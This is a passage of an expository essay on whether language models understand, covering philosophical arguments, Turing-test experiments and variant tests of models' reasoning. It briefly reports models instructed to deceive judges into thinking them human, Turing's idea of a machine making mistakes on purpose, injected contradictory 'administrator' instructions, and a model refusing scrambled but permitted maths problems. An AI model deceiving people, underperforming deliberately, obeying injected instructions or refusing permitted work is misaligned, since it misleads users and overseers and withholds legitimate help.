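The first premise, that a language model only predicts the next word, could describe the goal of training, the form of the output or the processing in between. It is roughly true of the goal and the output, allowing for later training on feedback, but it tells us very little about the processing. For example, a system might have to complete the sentence "The rot took a third of the beams' width and none of their depth, so the fifty spectators were …". To predict "safe" here and "doomed" when the rot has taken a third of the depth, and to do this reliably for beams of any size, it has to do something equivalent to working out the strength of the beam. A system that got one famous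 example right because it had seen the sentence before would also be predicting the next word.

Inferring from this simple description that a model lacks an ability, without further evidence, is the redescription fallacy. Millière and Buckner list six kinds of evidence about a language model: its architecture, learning objective, size, training data, behaviour, and internal representations and computations. People who say "just" usually cite the first four. Millière and Buckner consider these often insufficient, because they are largely known before anyone has looked at what the trained model does.

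The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocked the habit as "justaism" in a 2024 talk, "The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI". The name comes from phrases like "just a next-token predictor" and "just a stochastic parrot", and he answered them, much as Rapaport does, with the comparison to neurons. Zak Hussain, Rui Mata and Dirk Wulff adopted the term in *A Rebuttal of Two Common Deflationary Stances Against LLM Cognition* (2025). They object that critics call models "just" something simple without specifying which capacities the models lack or giving evidence that they lack them.

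None of this shows that a language model understands anything. Someone who argues that a toaster doesn't understand bread because it is just a set of hot wires commits the same fallacy, but the conclusion is true. The comparison with neurons isn't positive evidence either, since it shows that the argument would be just as bad if applied to people, not that people and models are alike. Hussain and his co-authors' demand also applies to anyone who says that a model understands, who should likewise specify the ability and produce the evidence.

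A careful sceptic can argue from the training objective that a model probably relies on superficial clues. Training rewards a correct prediction whether the model worked out the strength of a beam or used a superficial clue in the wording, and such clues are common. We would therefore expect a model that has learned the clues to predict familiar text well. This is a much better argument than saying that a model "just" predicts text, but it can't show that understanding is impossible, only that familiar questions are a poor way to look for it.

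### Lucas, Penrose and the limits of proof

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), tried to prove that human minds can do something no computer can. Both relied on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

Take a formal system $F$, a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, and suppose that it includes basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence $G_F$ that amounts to "$F$ can't prove this sentence". If $F$ is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, then it can't prove $G_F$. But that is what $G_F$ claims, so $G_F$ is true. Lucas and Penrose argue roughly as follows:

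1. Suppose that a computable system $F$ captures everything that a human mathematician can establish.
2. If $F$ is consistent, it can't prove $G_F$.
3. The mathematician can see that $G_F$ is true.
4. So she can establish something that $F$ can't, which contradicts the supposition.

The standard objection, which Hilary Putnam made as early as 1960, concerns step 3. What Gödel's reasoning entitles her to is a conditional, that $G_F$ is true if $F$ is consistent. The system can prove that much too:

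$$F \vdash \mathrm{Con}(F) \rightarrow G_F$$

She has to know that $F$ is consistent to get from the conditional to $G_F$. She may have good reason to think that a textbook system is consistent. But a system that captured all of her own mathematical thinking would be enormously complicated, and she might not be able to tell whether it was consistent, or even recognise it as hers. Experts have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them.

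Lucas answered that people's inconsistencies are like the occasional faults of a machine, and that when we notice a contradiction we withdraw something instead of going on to believe everything. This may be true, but people can want to be consistent and correct their mistakes as they turn up without knowing that their whole way of reasoning is free of contradiction.

The argument would have little bearing on a question about beams even if it were sound. It also assumes that a machine prints only theorems. A language model can output a claim in one conversation and its negation in the next, and no theorem prevents it from typing out $G_F$ with a correct account of why it is true, though we would still have to ask whether it understood that account.

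### More than one kind of understanding

Sahlgren and Carlsson think that most of these disputes rest on what they call the singleton fallacy, the assumption that understanding is a single thing which a system either has or lacks. When someone struggling towards you with a heavy box calls out "Door!", several kinds of understanding could be involved. One lets you use the word correctly in sentences, a second lets you point to the door, a third lets you realise that the person wants help, and a fourth lets you open the door. You could have any of these without the next. Someone who replies "Yes, it is" knows what a door is but hasn't realised that the person wants help.

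They object to Bender and Koller's definition because it covers mainly the third kind. A scripted program that phones restaurants to book tables has a plan and sorts the replies it gets into types of intention. They argue that, by this definition, the program would understand language more fully than a model that does almost as well as people on reading comprehension tests, which they find absurd. They grant that a text-only model can't perform a backflip or recognise a bear. But it can know how the parts of a language fit together, and they see no theoretical reason why that shouldn't count as real understanding. Millière and Buckner similarly distinguish the ability to define, paraphrase and infer from the ability to apply words to things.

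This largely explains why neither argument addresses the other. The octopus can't find a coconut, and Piantadosi and Hill reply that it knows what follows from something being a coconut. Both claims can be true. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-technology researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Respondents may have disagreed partly because they had different senses in mind.

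But dividing understanding into kinds doesn't show that each kind counts as understanding. A critic may say that knowing how words fit together is what he means by a mechanical grasp of language. For the footbridge, he would have to explain why working out from a new description that forty people are safe and fifty aren't doesn't count as grasping what the question is about. The kind of understanding also needs to be fixed before the test, because otherwise a defender can wait for the results and name whichever kind the model happened to show, without risking being wrong.

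### What evidence could change

*Agentic Large Language Models* also cites the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who holds that researchers should study models' representations, rather than rely on thought experiments alone, to settle whether models have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. Several of the arguments depend on facts that researchers can study. The original octopus story included a prediction about what a text-trained system would get wrong, and later models have undermined that prediction. Whether a system has learned only from form depends on its training. Haugeland's paradox leaves open whether rules that work on form respect meaning, and that depends on how the trained model turns its input into an answer. The complaint about prediction depends on the same process, once a critic has said which ability is missing. Claims about intentions are harder to test,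 but if a model kept to one reading of an ambiguous sentence and planned its next sentences accordingly, that would be evidence against the parrot comparison.

Searle's Chinese room argument grants perfect answers at the outset. A discovery about a program's inner workings wouldn't change his conclusion either, because he would count it as more symbol manipulation. The rewritten octopus story, in which nobody ever notices the switch, also rules out conversation as evidence. Searle's claim still has content, since he can describe an exception, a machine with the same causal powers as a brain. But it depends on step 3 and on what he takes understanding to be, and people have to argue about those directly. No test of a language model could count for or against the Lucas and Penrose argument either, because it concerns what human mathematicians can know about their own consistency.

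Someone who accepts Searle's argument that running a program isn't enough for understanding still has to decide when to rely on a chatbot. Before he acts on its advice about whether a bridge is safe for people to cross, he needs to know whether that advice depends on the condition of the beams. He won't call that dependence understanding, so he will need another term for it.

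## Why good conversation does not settle the question

The man who wants advice about the footbridge could talk to the chatbot for a while and see whether it seems to know what it is talking about. Most people judge chatbots this way, and philosophers recommended something similar long before computers existed.

### Descartes's two tests

René Descartes thought that a skilled enough craftsman could build a mechanical monkey that nobody could tell from a real one. In the fifth part of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he argued that people could always tell a mechanical human from a real one, and he proposed two tests for doing so.

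Descartes's first test was conversation. He allowed that a machine might speak, and might even ask what you wanted if you touched it in one place, or cry out that you were hurting it if you touched another. But he thought it could never arrange its words to respond to the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. His second test was whether a machine could act well in every kind of situation. It might do some things better than any of us, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

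Descartes gave the same reason for both. He held that reason is a universal instrument that serves in any situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought no machine could hold enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life. He called such a machine "morally impossible", which then meant impossible in practice, though not contradictory.

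In 1936 Turing described a universal machine, a single device that can carry out any computable procedure once it has the instructions. A computer therefore doesn't need new parts for each new reply, as one of Descartes's premises assumed. Descartes may still have been right about machines that do need them, and testers still use an idea from his second test, that a strange failure can reveal how a machine produced its successes.

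### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's questions

In his 1949 lecture "The Mind of Mechanical Man", the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson required more of a machine than good replies. He said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, "and not by the chance fall of symbols". The machine would also have to know that it had written the sonnet.

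Part of this demand is about feeling. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing answered that nobody could meet that part if it were taken strictly, because the only way to be certain that a machine feels would be to be that machine. The same is true of other people. But the complaint about the chance fall of symbols is about understanding, which Turing thought an examiner could investigate by asking questions.

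Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet it has written, which begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick, who reminds people of Christmas, wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. A machine that had only memorised the sonnet would have been stuck at the first question. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that kept answering this well "an easy contrivance".

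*The Trouble with the Turing Test*, an essay in The New Atlantis, objects that we don't decide whether people can think by listening to their answers, because we assume they can as soon as we see that they are human. This is true, but Turing's examiner wants to know something narrower, whether the candidate understands the sonnet, and he can't find that out by looking at the candidate. The essay also credits Turing with seeing that the sign to look for is a responsive answer, not a correct one.

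In Turing's better-known proposal, a game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass as the woman. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question is whether the interrogator misidentifies the players as often as before. Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. These figures were a forecast, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, though many people have treated them as the pass mark.

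The imitation game and an oral examination reward different things. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, a player takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is a hundred too low. An examiner would mark that answer wrong, but Turing explains later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

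### How language models have done

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the best-known recent version of the game, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, and first released their results in 2025. Each judge typed to a person and a program at once on a split screen, knowing that one of them was human, and had to say which after at most five minutes. The judges and human witnesses were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from a website that pays participants. They played 1,023 games that counted. A typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

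All the language models were instructed to convince the judge that they were human, and were given some background information. In some games, they were also given the persona of a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In a later experiment, every game lasted fifteen minutes.

| Experiment | Time allowed | Program | Games in which the judge took the program for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
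| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| | | Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| | | Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| | | GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| | | ELIZA | 23% |
| | | GPT-4o without persona | 21% |
| Jones and Bergen | 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 59% |
| | | Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| | | ELIZA | 17% |

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues dispute that these models passed in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025). They argue that nobody had followed Turing's rules, which set no time limit and use a game between a man and a woman as the standard of comparison. They ran this game and the human-machine game without a time limit. In 37 games against GPT-4-Turbo, only one judge took the program for the human. They found that judges needed more than five minutes, and suspect that short games explain the earlier successes.

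The time limit may have helped the programs a little. Among the paid participants, Llama's share fell from 65 per cent in the short games to 56 per cent in the long ones, though a drop of that size could be chance. But GPT-4-Turbo is an older model than GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so the time limit isn't the only difference between the experiments.

A newer model has since done well in untimed games. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because it would have seen less Finnish than English and because spoken Finnish differs so much from the written language. They asked the model to write its own instructions for playing a human. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. This met the standard they had set in advance for a pass, but 36 games are too few to rule out that judges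 of this kind would be right about two times in three. The model was also told to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one clue.

Speech seems to be harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 84 per cent of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. But an odd voice can reveal that a speaker is a machine without showing that it understood any less.

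### What deceiving a judge measures

GPT-4.5 deceived twice as large a share of judges, 73 per cent instead of 36, when its instructions described a shy young person who uses slang. The model had the same weights in both cases, so its understanding of the world had not doubled. The share of judges deceived is also a poor measure of understanding because ELIZA, which has only a few dozen keywords, scored about the same as GPT-4o.

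The judges mostly weren't looking for understanding. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61 per cent of the games, and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Judges cited writing style more often than any other reason for their verdicts, and some judged ELIZA human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Rapaport, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, distinguishes friendly conversation from aggressive probing. Most of these games were friendly conversation, whereas Turing's questions about the sonnet, though polite, are probing.

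Judges also had mistaken ideas about machines. In the Finnish games, judges argued 23 times that an answer must be human because it was in colloquial Finnish. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times.

A judge who can't tell a program from a person may have missed real differences between them. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected written answers from people and from GPT-5 to questions about short stories in which characters deceive or misunderstand each other. They then showed judges one human and one machine answer to the same question and asked them to pick the human one. People did only slightly better than chance. GPT-5 did far better, and a simple statistical model that used features such as typing errors and punctuation separated the two kinds of answer with about 93 per cent accuracy. But telling the answers apart reveals little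 about understanding, since a writer can understand a story perfectly and still punctuate badly.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human. This explains how GPT-4.5 could beat the real humans, which looks paradoxical if the aim is to be indistinguishable from them. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that, by the logic of the test, the best possible score for a machine is 50 per cent.

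Losing the imitation game also proves little. The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the game tests specifically for human intelligence. He imagined islanders who have only ever seen seagulls fly, and who decide that a thing can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. A helicopter would fail their test even though it flies. Similarly, a machine might understand bridges thoroughly and still lose because it can't give a plausible account of its weekend.

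### Block's table

These complaints are about careless judges and a badly chosen goal. A test could fix both by letting the machine admit what it is and asking only searching questions. But Ned Block argued in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that even perfect answers in such a conversation wouldn't guarantee intelligence.

Suppose the conversation will last an hour. Block's imaginary programmers write in advance a sensible reply to everything the judge could type first, then to everything he could type next, and so on, with enough replies to fill the hour. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what one particular person, such as somebody's Aunt Bertha, would say. The machine stores the replies in a lookup table, which pairs each possible input (here, the whole conversation so far) with a prewritten output. When the judge types something, the machine finds the matching entry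 and prints the reply.

Block's machine could say everything that Turing's machine says about winter's days and Mr Pickwick, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. The programmers needed to understand poetry to write the machine's entries, but the machine only matches strings to those entries.

The table poses a harder problem than ELIZA for anyone who judges understanding by behaviour. ELIZA gave much the same replies whatever the patient said about herself, but the table's replies change appropriately whenever the question changes. Someone who holds that understanding is only the ability to respond well must therefore either accept that the table understands or add a condition about how the responses are produced. Block added such a condition, holding that whether a reply is intelligent depends partly on the kind of processing that produced it.

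Nobody could build the table. Suppose that the judge and the machine use only 10,000 different words and exchange 100 words between them, which takes less than a minute to say aloud. The number of possible exchanges is

$$10{,}000^{100} = (10^4)^{100} = 10^{400}$$

Most of the possible exchanges are gibberish, but leaving those out doesn't reduce their number enough. If only ten of the 10,000 words could sensibly come next at each point in a 100-word exchange, there would still be $10^{100}$ exchanges. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so there would be $10^{20}$ exchanges for every atom.

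Block knew that his machine was far too big to exist. He was arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and a coherent exception refutes such a claim even if nobody can build it. He was right about that, so no amount of good behaviour logically guarantees understanding. But someone testing a real chatbot wants to know what could have produced its answers, and no system that fits inside the universe could converse so widely by pure lookup. Block's table is the machine Descartes had in mind, with a separate part for every reply, and Descartes's phrase "morally impossible" describes it well.

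The limit is much tighter for actual models. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{12}$ possible three-word strings, so a model with 70 billion weights has fewer than one weight for every ten of them. A model can store some famous passages and common questions with their answers. But if someone describes a bridge in a hundred words that nobody has put together before, and the model gives an apt reply, it must have done something other than look up a stored answer.

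The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this point to defend conversation as a test in "The Turing Test as Interactive Proof" (2007). He argued that if we assume a machine isn't astronomically large, success in a long enough conversation is very good evidence that it can do more than replay stored responses.

A system can do more than replay stored replies and still respond mechanically. ELIZA could reply to any English sentence, including ones nobody had ever typed, because it used rules with blanks in them, and each such rule covers endlessly many sentences. A language model could have millions of these rules, much subtler than ELIZA's, and still have none about how beams carry loads. The arithmetic showing that a lookup table would be too large to store therefore doesn't rule out shallow rules that are short enough to store.

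### Kripke's other rule

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) explains why a long run of good answers can't by itself show even which rule a system is following.

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Somebody asks for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic suggests that you have got it wrong, because by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, which Kripke calls quus:

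$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All your past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes 125 the right answer and 5 the wrong one. Saying that you learned to count two heaps together doesn't answer him, because he can raise the same doubt about what you meant by "count". Saying that you were always disposed to answer 125 doesn't answer him either. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so being disposed to give an answer doesn't make it correct.

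A chatbot that has correctly compared a hundred pairs of beams, none more than half a metre deep, may be using the formula $bd^2$, or it may be using a rule that agrees with the formula up to half a metre and gives nonsense after that. Asking about deeper beams rules out this particular alternative, but there will always be another rule that goes wrong just beyond the deepest beam anyone has asked about.

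If the argument shows that the chatbot isn't really following the formula, it shows the same about the engineer, because she has also judged only a finite number of beams. Kripke's solution, which he finds in Wittgenstein, is that we say someone means addition when her answers agree with ours often enough for other people to rely on her. This leaves open whether a machine could belong to the community that does the relying. Either way, the sceptic's argument gives no reason to trust people's answers more than a model's.

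Testers only need to predict what someone will say next, not explain what makes it a fact that she means plus, which was Kripke's problem. Teachers have taught addition to millions of children, and a child who can add 56 and 56 doesn't usually answer 5 when she gets to 57. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, and some of their failures do look like quus. A model that keeps one number whole and splits the next into two tokens may add the first correctly and get the second wrong, even though a child would treat them alike. So the same hundred right answers justify less confidence about the next one when they come from a model than when they come from a person.

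### What a tester can infer

A tester can't eliminate every rule that could have produced the answers, but she can eliminate the likely ones. Suppose a chatbot correctly says whether the people on each of twelve bridges are safe. Tossing a coin would get all twelve right about once in 4,096 attempts, so the chatbot almost certainly wasn't guessing. But if the unsafe bridges were all rotten and the safe ones all sound, it could have got every answer right by looking for the word "rot".

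She would have learned more from one rotten bridge with only thirty people on it than from a dozen more like the earlier ones, because the formula and the shortcut give different answers there. The original footbridge kept enough strength for forty, so the thirty are safe. Turing's examiner did something similar when he brought up Christmas, because a machine that merely associated winter with gloom would have had no good reply. The evidence a conversation provides therefore depends less on its length or naturalness than on whether the questions separate understanding from the particular shortcuts a system might be using.

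If the chatbot keeps giving the right answer at such points, the tester may reasonably conclude that whatever produces its answers is sensitive to rot, width, depth and load, at least over the range of bridges she has tried. Block's table doesn't undermine that conclusion, because the chatbot can't be such a table. Quus doesn't undermine it either, unless she has some reason to expect a break just beyond that range. The man who wants to cross the footbridge can use her conclusion if his bridge is like the ones she asked about. If it is much longer, or made of steel, he needs somebody to ask the chatbot about bridges like his.

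## Tests that change the question

Researchers now write thousands of questions to separate understanding from shortcuts. They take a question that a model answers correctly, change it without changing the understanding it requires, and compare the model's answers to the two versions. These variant tests are the most direct way to find out whether an answer is mechanical in the sense of rote.

### How a variant test works

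The tester starts by choosing a criterion of understanding, a step that AI researchers often skip. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that they mostly treat a score on a benchmark (a shared set of questions for comparing systems) as the ability itself. A tester whose criterion is extension to new cases can say in advance which wrong answers would count against the model.

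She then writes variants of the question. Some changes should leave the answer the same, such as moving the footbridge to another river. Others should change it, such as saying that the rot took a third of the beams' width but none of their depth. She needs both kinds, because a model that repeats a memorised answer will pass every variant whose answer stays the same. The most useful variants are those where the memorised answer is wrong in a recognisable way, because she can then tell where a mistake came from.

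Next she checks for contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. If the developers let her, she can search that data for the wording of her questions. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, warns that such searches can't rule out paraphrases. It also describes a check by Jain and colleagues that compares models' scores on older and newer problems. DeepSeek's models and GPT-4o did much worse on programming problems from the website LeetCode that appeared after the models' release or the end of their training data. That suggests contamination, though the newer problems may be few and may also be harder.

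A variant test can expose memorisation of the original questions by comparing a model's results on the originals with its results on the variants, but only if the model hasn't trained on the variants too. Once researchers publish the variants, later models may train on them, so passing a well-known variant test from 2024 is weaker evidence of understanding today than it was then.

The tester puts each question in a fresh conversation, so that the model can't use the original to answer the variant, and keeps the instructions the same. If the model does worse on the variants, she still has to rule out other causes. The variants may contain harder sums or be ambiguous, and the model may have refused to answer or reached its length limit.

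### What a drop in the score means

Suppose a tester gives a chatbot 200 questions about beams and a variant of each. The chatbot answers 184 of the originals and 160 of the variants correctly.

| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 154 | 30 | 184 |
| Original wrong | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The score falls from 92 to 80 per cent, a drop of 12 points. To see whether this could be luck, she looks only at the 36 pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. If changing the question made no difference, about half of these should go from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. McNemar's test measures how far the actual numbers, 30 and 6, are from an even split:

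$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30 - 6)^2}{30 + 6} = \frac{576}{36} = 16.0$$

Chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in 10,000 tests, so the drop is real for questions of this kind. Its true size is probably between 6 and 18 points.

She can't tell from the 16.0 figure why the score fell. If the variants had larger numbers in them, the chatbot may have understood beams but made mistakes in multiplication. She also can't conclude from the drop that the chatbot generally recites. Even if recitation explains all 30 losses, they are only 16 per cent of the originals it got right. It also answered the variants of the other 154 correctly, although a shortcut that works on both versions would give the same result.

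The test also assumes that each pair is separate evidence. If she had written all 200 pairs by filling different numbers into ten templates, and the chatbot had trouble with one template, the same trouble would show up twenty times. The best-known variant test also generates many questions from each template.

### New names and new numbers

In 2024 many researchers measured models' mathematical ability with GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 word problems for schoolchildren. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models, with eight worked examples to show the models what to do.

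Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the 100 original problems than they typically did on the 50 new sets, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. They also concluded, much more broadly, that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to reproduce steps from their training data.

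Part of their evidence was that a model's score varied from one set of 100 to the next, although only names and numbers had changed. For the small model Gemma2-9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. But some variation is inevitable. If a model had an 80 per cent chance of getting each problem right, its score on 100 problems would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

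or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart. A gap of 12 points is therefore no sign of anything unusual. It shows that the model makes mistakes, which its average score had already shown.

The drop from the originals to the variants is better evidence, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found it less widespread than it had looked. They retested 20 of the 25 models and used a statistical method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models had a drop that chance couldn't easily explain. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range didn't increase significantly. Once Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, the drop was no longer significant in four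 of the eight models.

They then changed the worked examples to find out what was going wrong. The small model phi-2 still did worse on the new problems when the examples explained the solution in different words. When the examples were short programs, so that phi-2 only had to write a program and a computer did the arithmetic, the difference disappeared. It seems phi-2 could set up the new problems but couldn't do the arithmetic. Another small model, gemma-2b, improved when the examples first listed the known quantities, which suggests that it had been losing track of which number belonged to what. They found an explanation other than patterns learned from the training data for all but two of the eight models.

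A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and 100 originals are too few to detect a small one reliably. The 21 models that did better on the originals don't count as 21 independent findings, because they all answered the same 100 problems, which happened to have smaller numbers. A few of these models probably did recite, and several probably failed for reasons that have little to do with reciting. The models that Długosz and colleagues ran were all older ones with fewer than 30 billion weights, so the results don't settle how today's largest models would do.

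### Irrelevant details

A second test by Mirzadeh and colleagues is harder to explain away. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The model has to work out how many kiwis he has. Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

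This is a good variant because the wrong answer is specific. In school problems nearly every number matters, and a remark about some of the items often means that the pupil should subtract them. A model that has learned to subtract in such cases, and doesn't consider what the remark is about, will answer 185. Scores fell in every model that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, by over 65 per cent in the worst case. Giving a model eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem that lacked the irrelevant clause mostly didn't help.

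Still, a longer problem might be harder whatever the extra words are about, so Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, controlled for length. They wrote their own problems with irrelevant clauses, because the original set was never released, and a matching set in which the extra clause was a neutral description with the same length and numbers. If a model fails when the clause is about the kiwis' size but not when it is a neutral description, length isn't the cause. They mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B, a model from late 2024 that irrelevant clauses could still mislead.

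Some newer models ignore such clauses. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) had a language model write thousands of altered versions of the 100 problems behind *GSM-Symbolic*. She tested four models on the 4,473 versions that passed automatic checks. The table compares the models' scores on the unchanged problems with those on three kinds of altered problem. Scores on the altered problems give more weight to versions that differ more from the original.

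| Model | Unchanged problems | Irrelevant sentences added | Text padded with inessential detail | Contradictory instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 97% | 99% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 95% | 93% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Phi4-mini | 72% | 73% | 78% | 56% |

Irrelevant sentences greatly lowered GPT-4o-mini's score but barely changed the scores of the other three models. Susceptibility to irrelevant information therefore varies between language models. General ability alone doesn't explain the difference, since Phi4-mini, the weakest of the four on the unchanged problems, scored about the same with the irrelevant sentences added.

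Contradictory instructions lowered the scores of all four models, but this is weak evidence about whether the models understand arithmetic. The added text might be an instruction to disregard part of the problem, or it might be presented as a message from an administrator. A model that follows it may have understood the problem perfectly but misjudged which instructions to follow.

Golsefid also changed problems to make them unanswerable, so the right response was to say so. The models recognised missing essential information at least 92 per cent of the time, but when the premise was impossible, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini recognised it only 7 or 8 per cent of the time. They usually did the arithmetic and gave a number, which is like answering "minus three" when asked how many eggs a woman with nine has left after giving away twelve.

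Her instructions asked for a final numerical answer, which may have encouraged the models to produce one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models still objected when information was missing. One possible reason for the difference is that missing information prevents the calculation from being finished, but an impossible premise doesn't, so only someone who thinks about the eggs will notice the problem. This is fairly good evidence that the models' answers to these questions were mechanical. The evidence is weaker because GPT-4o-mini graded the responses instead of people, and all four models are older than the leading models of 2026.

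### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

A more demanding kind of variant keeps the task and changes an assumption behind it. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with eleven tasks. One was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. In base 9, 45 + 36 = 82. The last digits add up to eleven, which is one nine and two ones, so the answer ends in 2 and 1 carries over. Then 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8. Someone who falls back on ordinary arithmetic will answer 81. Other tasks used chess with the starting places of knights and bishops swapped, and a programming language that numbered the items in a list from one instead of zero.

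A model might fail such a test only because it hasn't understood the new rule, so Wu and his colleagues added simple questions to check for this. For base 9, they asked what number comes after a given one, which requires knowing when to carry but little other arithmetic.

GPT-4 and other models of the time did better than chance on the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. They also added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. A single general method for adding in any base wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, which suggests that the models' accuracy depended partly on how often each kind of sum appeared in their training data. But since they did better than chance, they weren't only reciting, and more likely had a method that worked best on problems close to familiar examples.

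Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, give some idea of how newer models cope with changed conventions. They rewrote problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, in 13 ways. In one version, the question listed words to be read as their opposites. In others, the letters of each word ran backwards, the text ran alternately up and down the columns of a grid, or two problems alternated word by word. The models received the decoding rule, and a program confirmed that following it recovered the original problem exactly.

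Golikov and colleagues found that leading models of early 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, largely coped with the rewritten questions. Five models with public weights did much worse. Their average loss of accuracy was as high as 54 per cent, and on some rewritings it reached 100 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored badly, but mainly because it refused to answer many of the questions. It may have refused because people also use scrambled text to slip forbidden requests past a model. Refusals were scored as wrong answers, but they aren't evidence that the model couldn't decode the text or solve the problem.

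The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 competitions, so their solutions were public before the newest models appeared, and none of the rewritings changed the answer. A model that decoded the text could in principle have recognised the problem and recalled its answer. Although the good results show that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't depend on the usual appearance of a question, the models might still fail on a competition problem whose mathematics had changed.

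### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists use a well-known kind of story to test whether a child can track what other people believe, an ability they call theory of mind. In one version, a girl finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate." A child who understands the story says the girl believes there is chocolate inside.

Keller and Eisenmann report that in 2024 GPT-4 did as well as people on a large collection of such tests, but that critics objected that the stories were probably in its training data. Michal Kosinski tried to avoid this by having a research assistant, who didn't know what he hoped to find, write forty new stories. GPT-4 still solved about as many as a six-year-old. The model probably wasn't reciting particular stories, but the new ones had much the same structure as the old, so a model could do well on them by using the rule that people in such stories believe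 the label.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), by Tomer Ullman, tests whether a model understands what a person can see or just follows a rule that people believe labels. In the original task, a girl finds a mislabeled bag of popcorn and can't see inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the label shouldn't fool her. GPT-3.5 passed the original version but often answered the altered one as if she still couldn't see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that such models probably don't have theory of mind.

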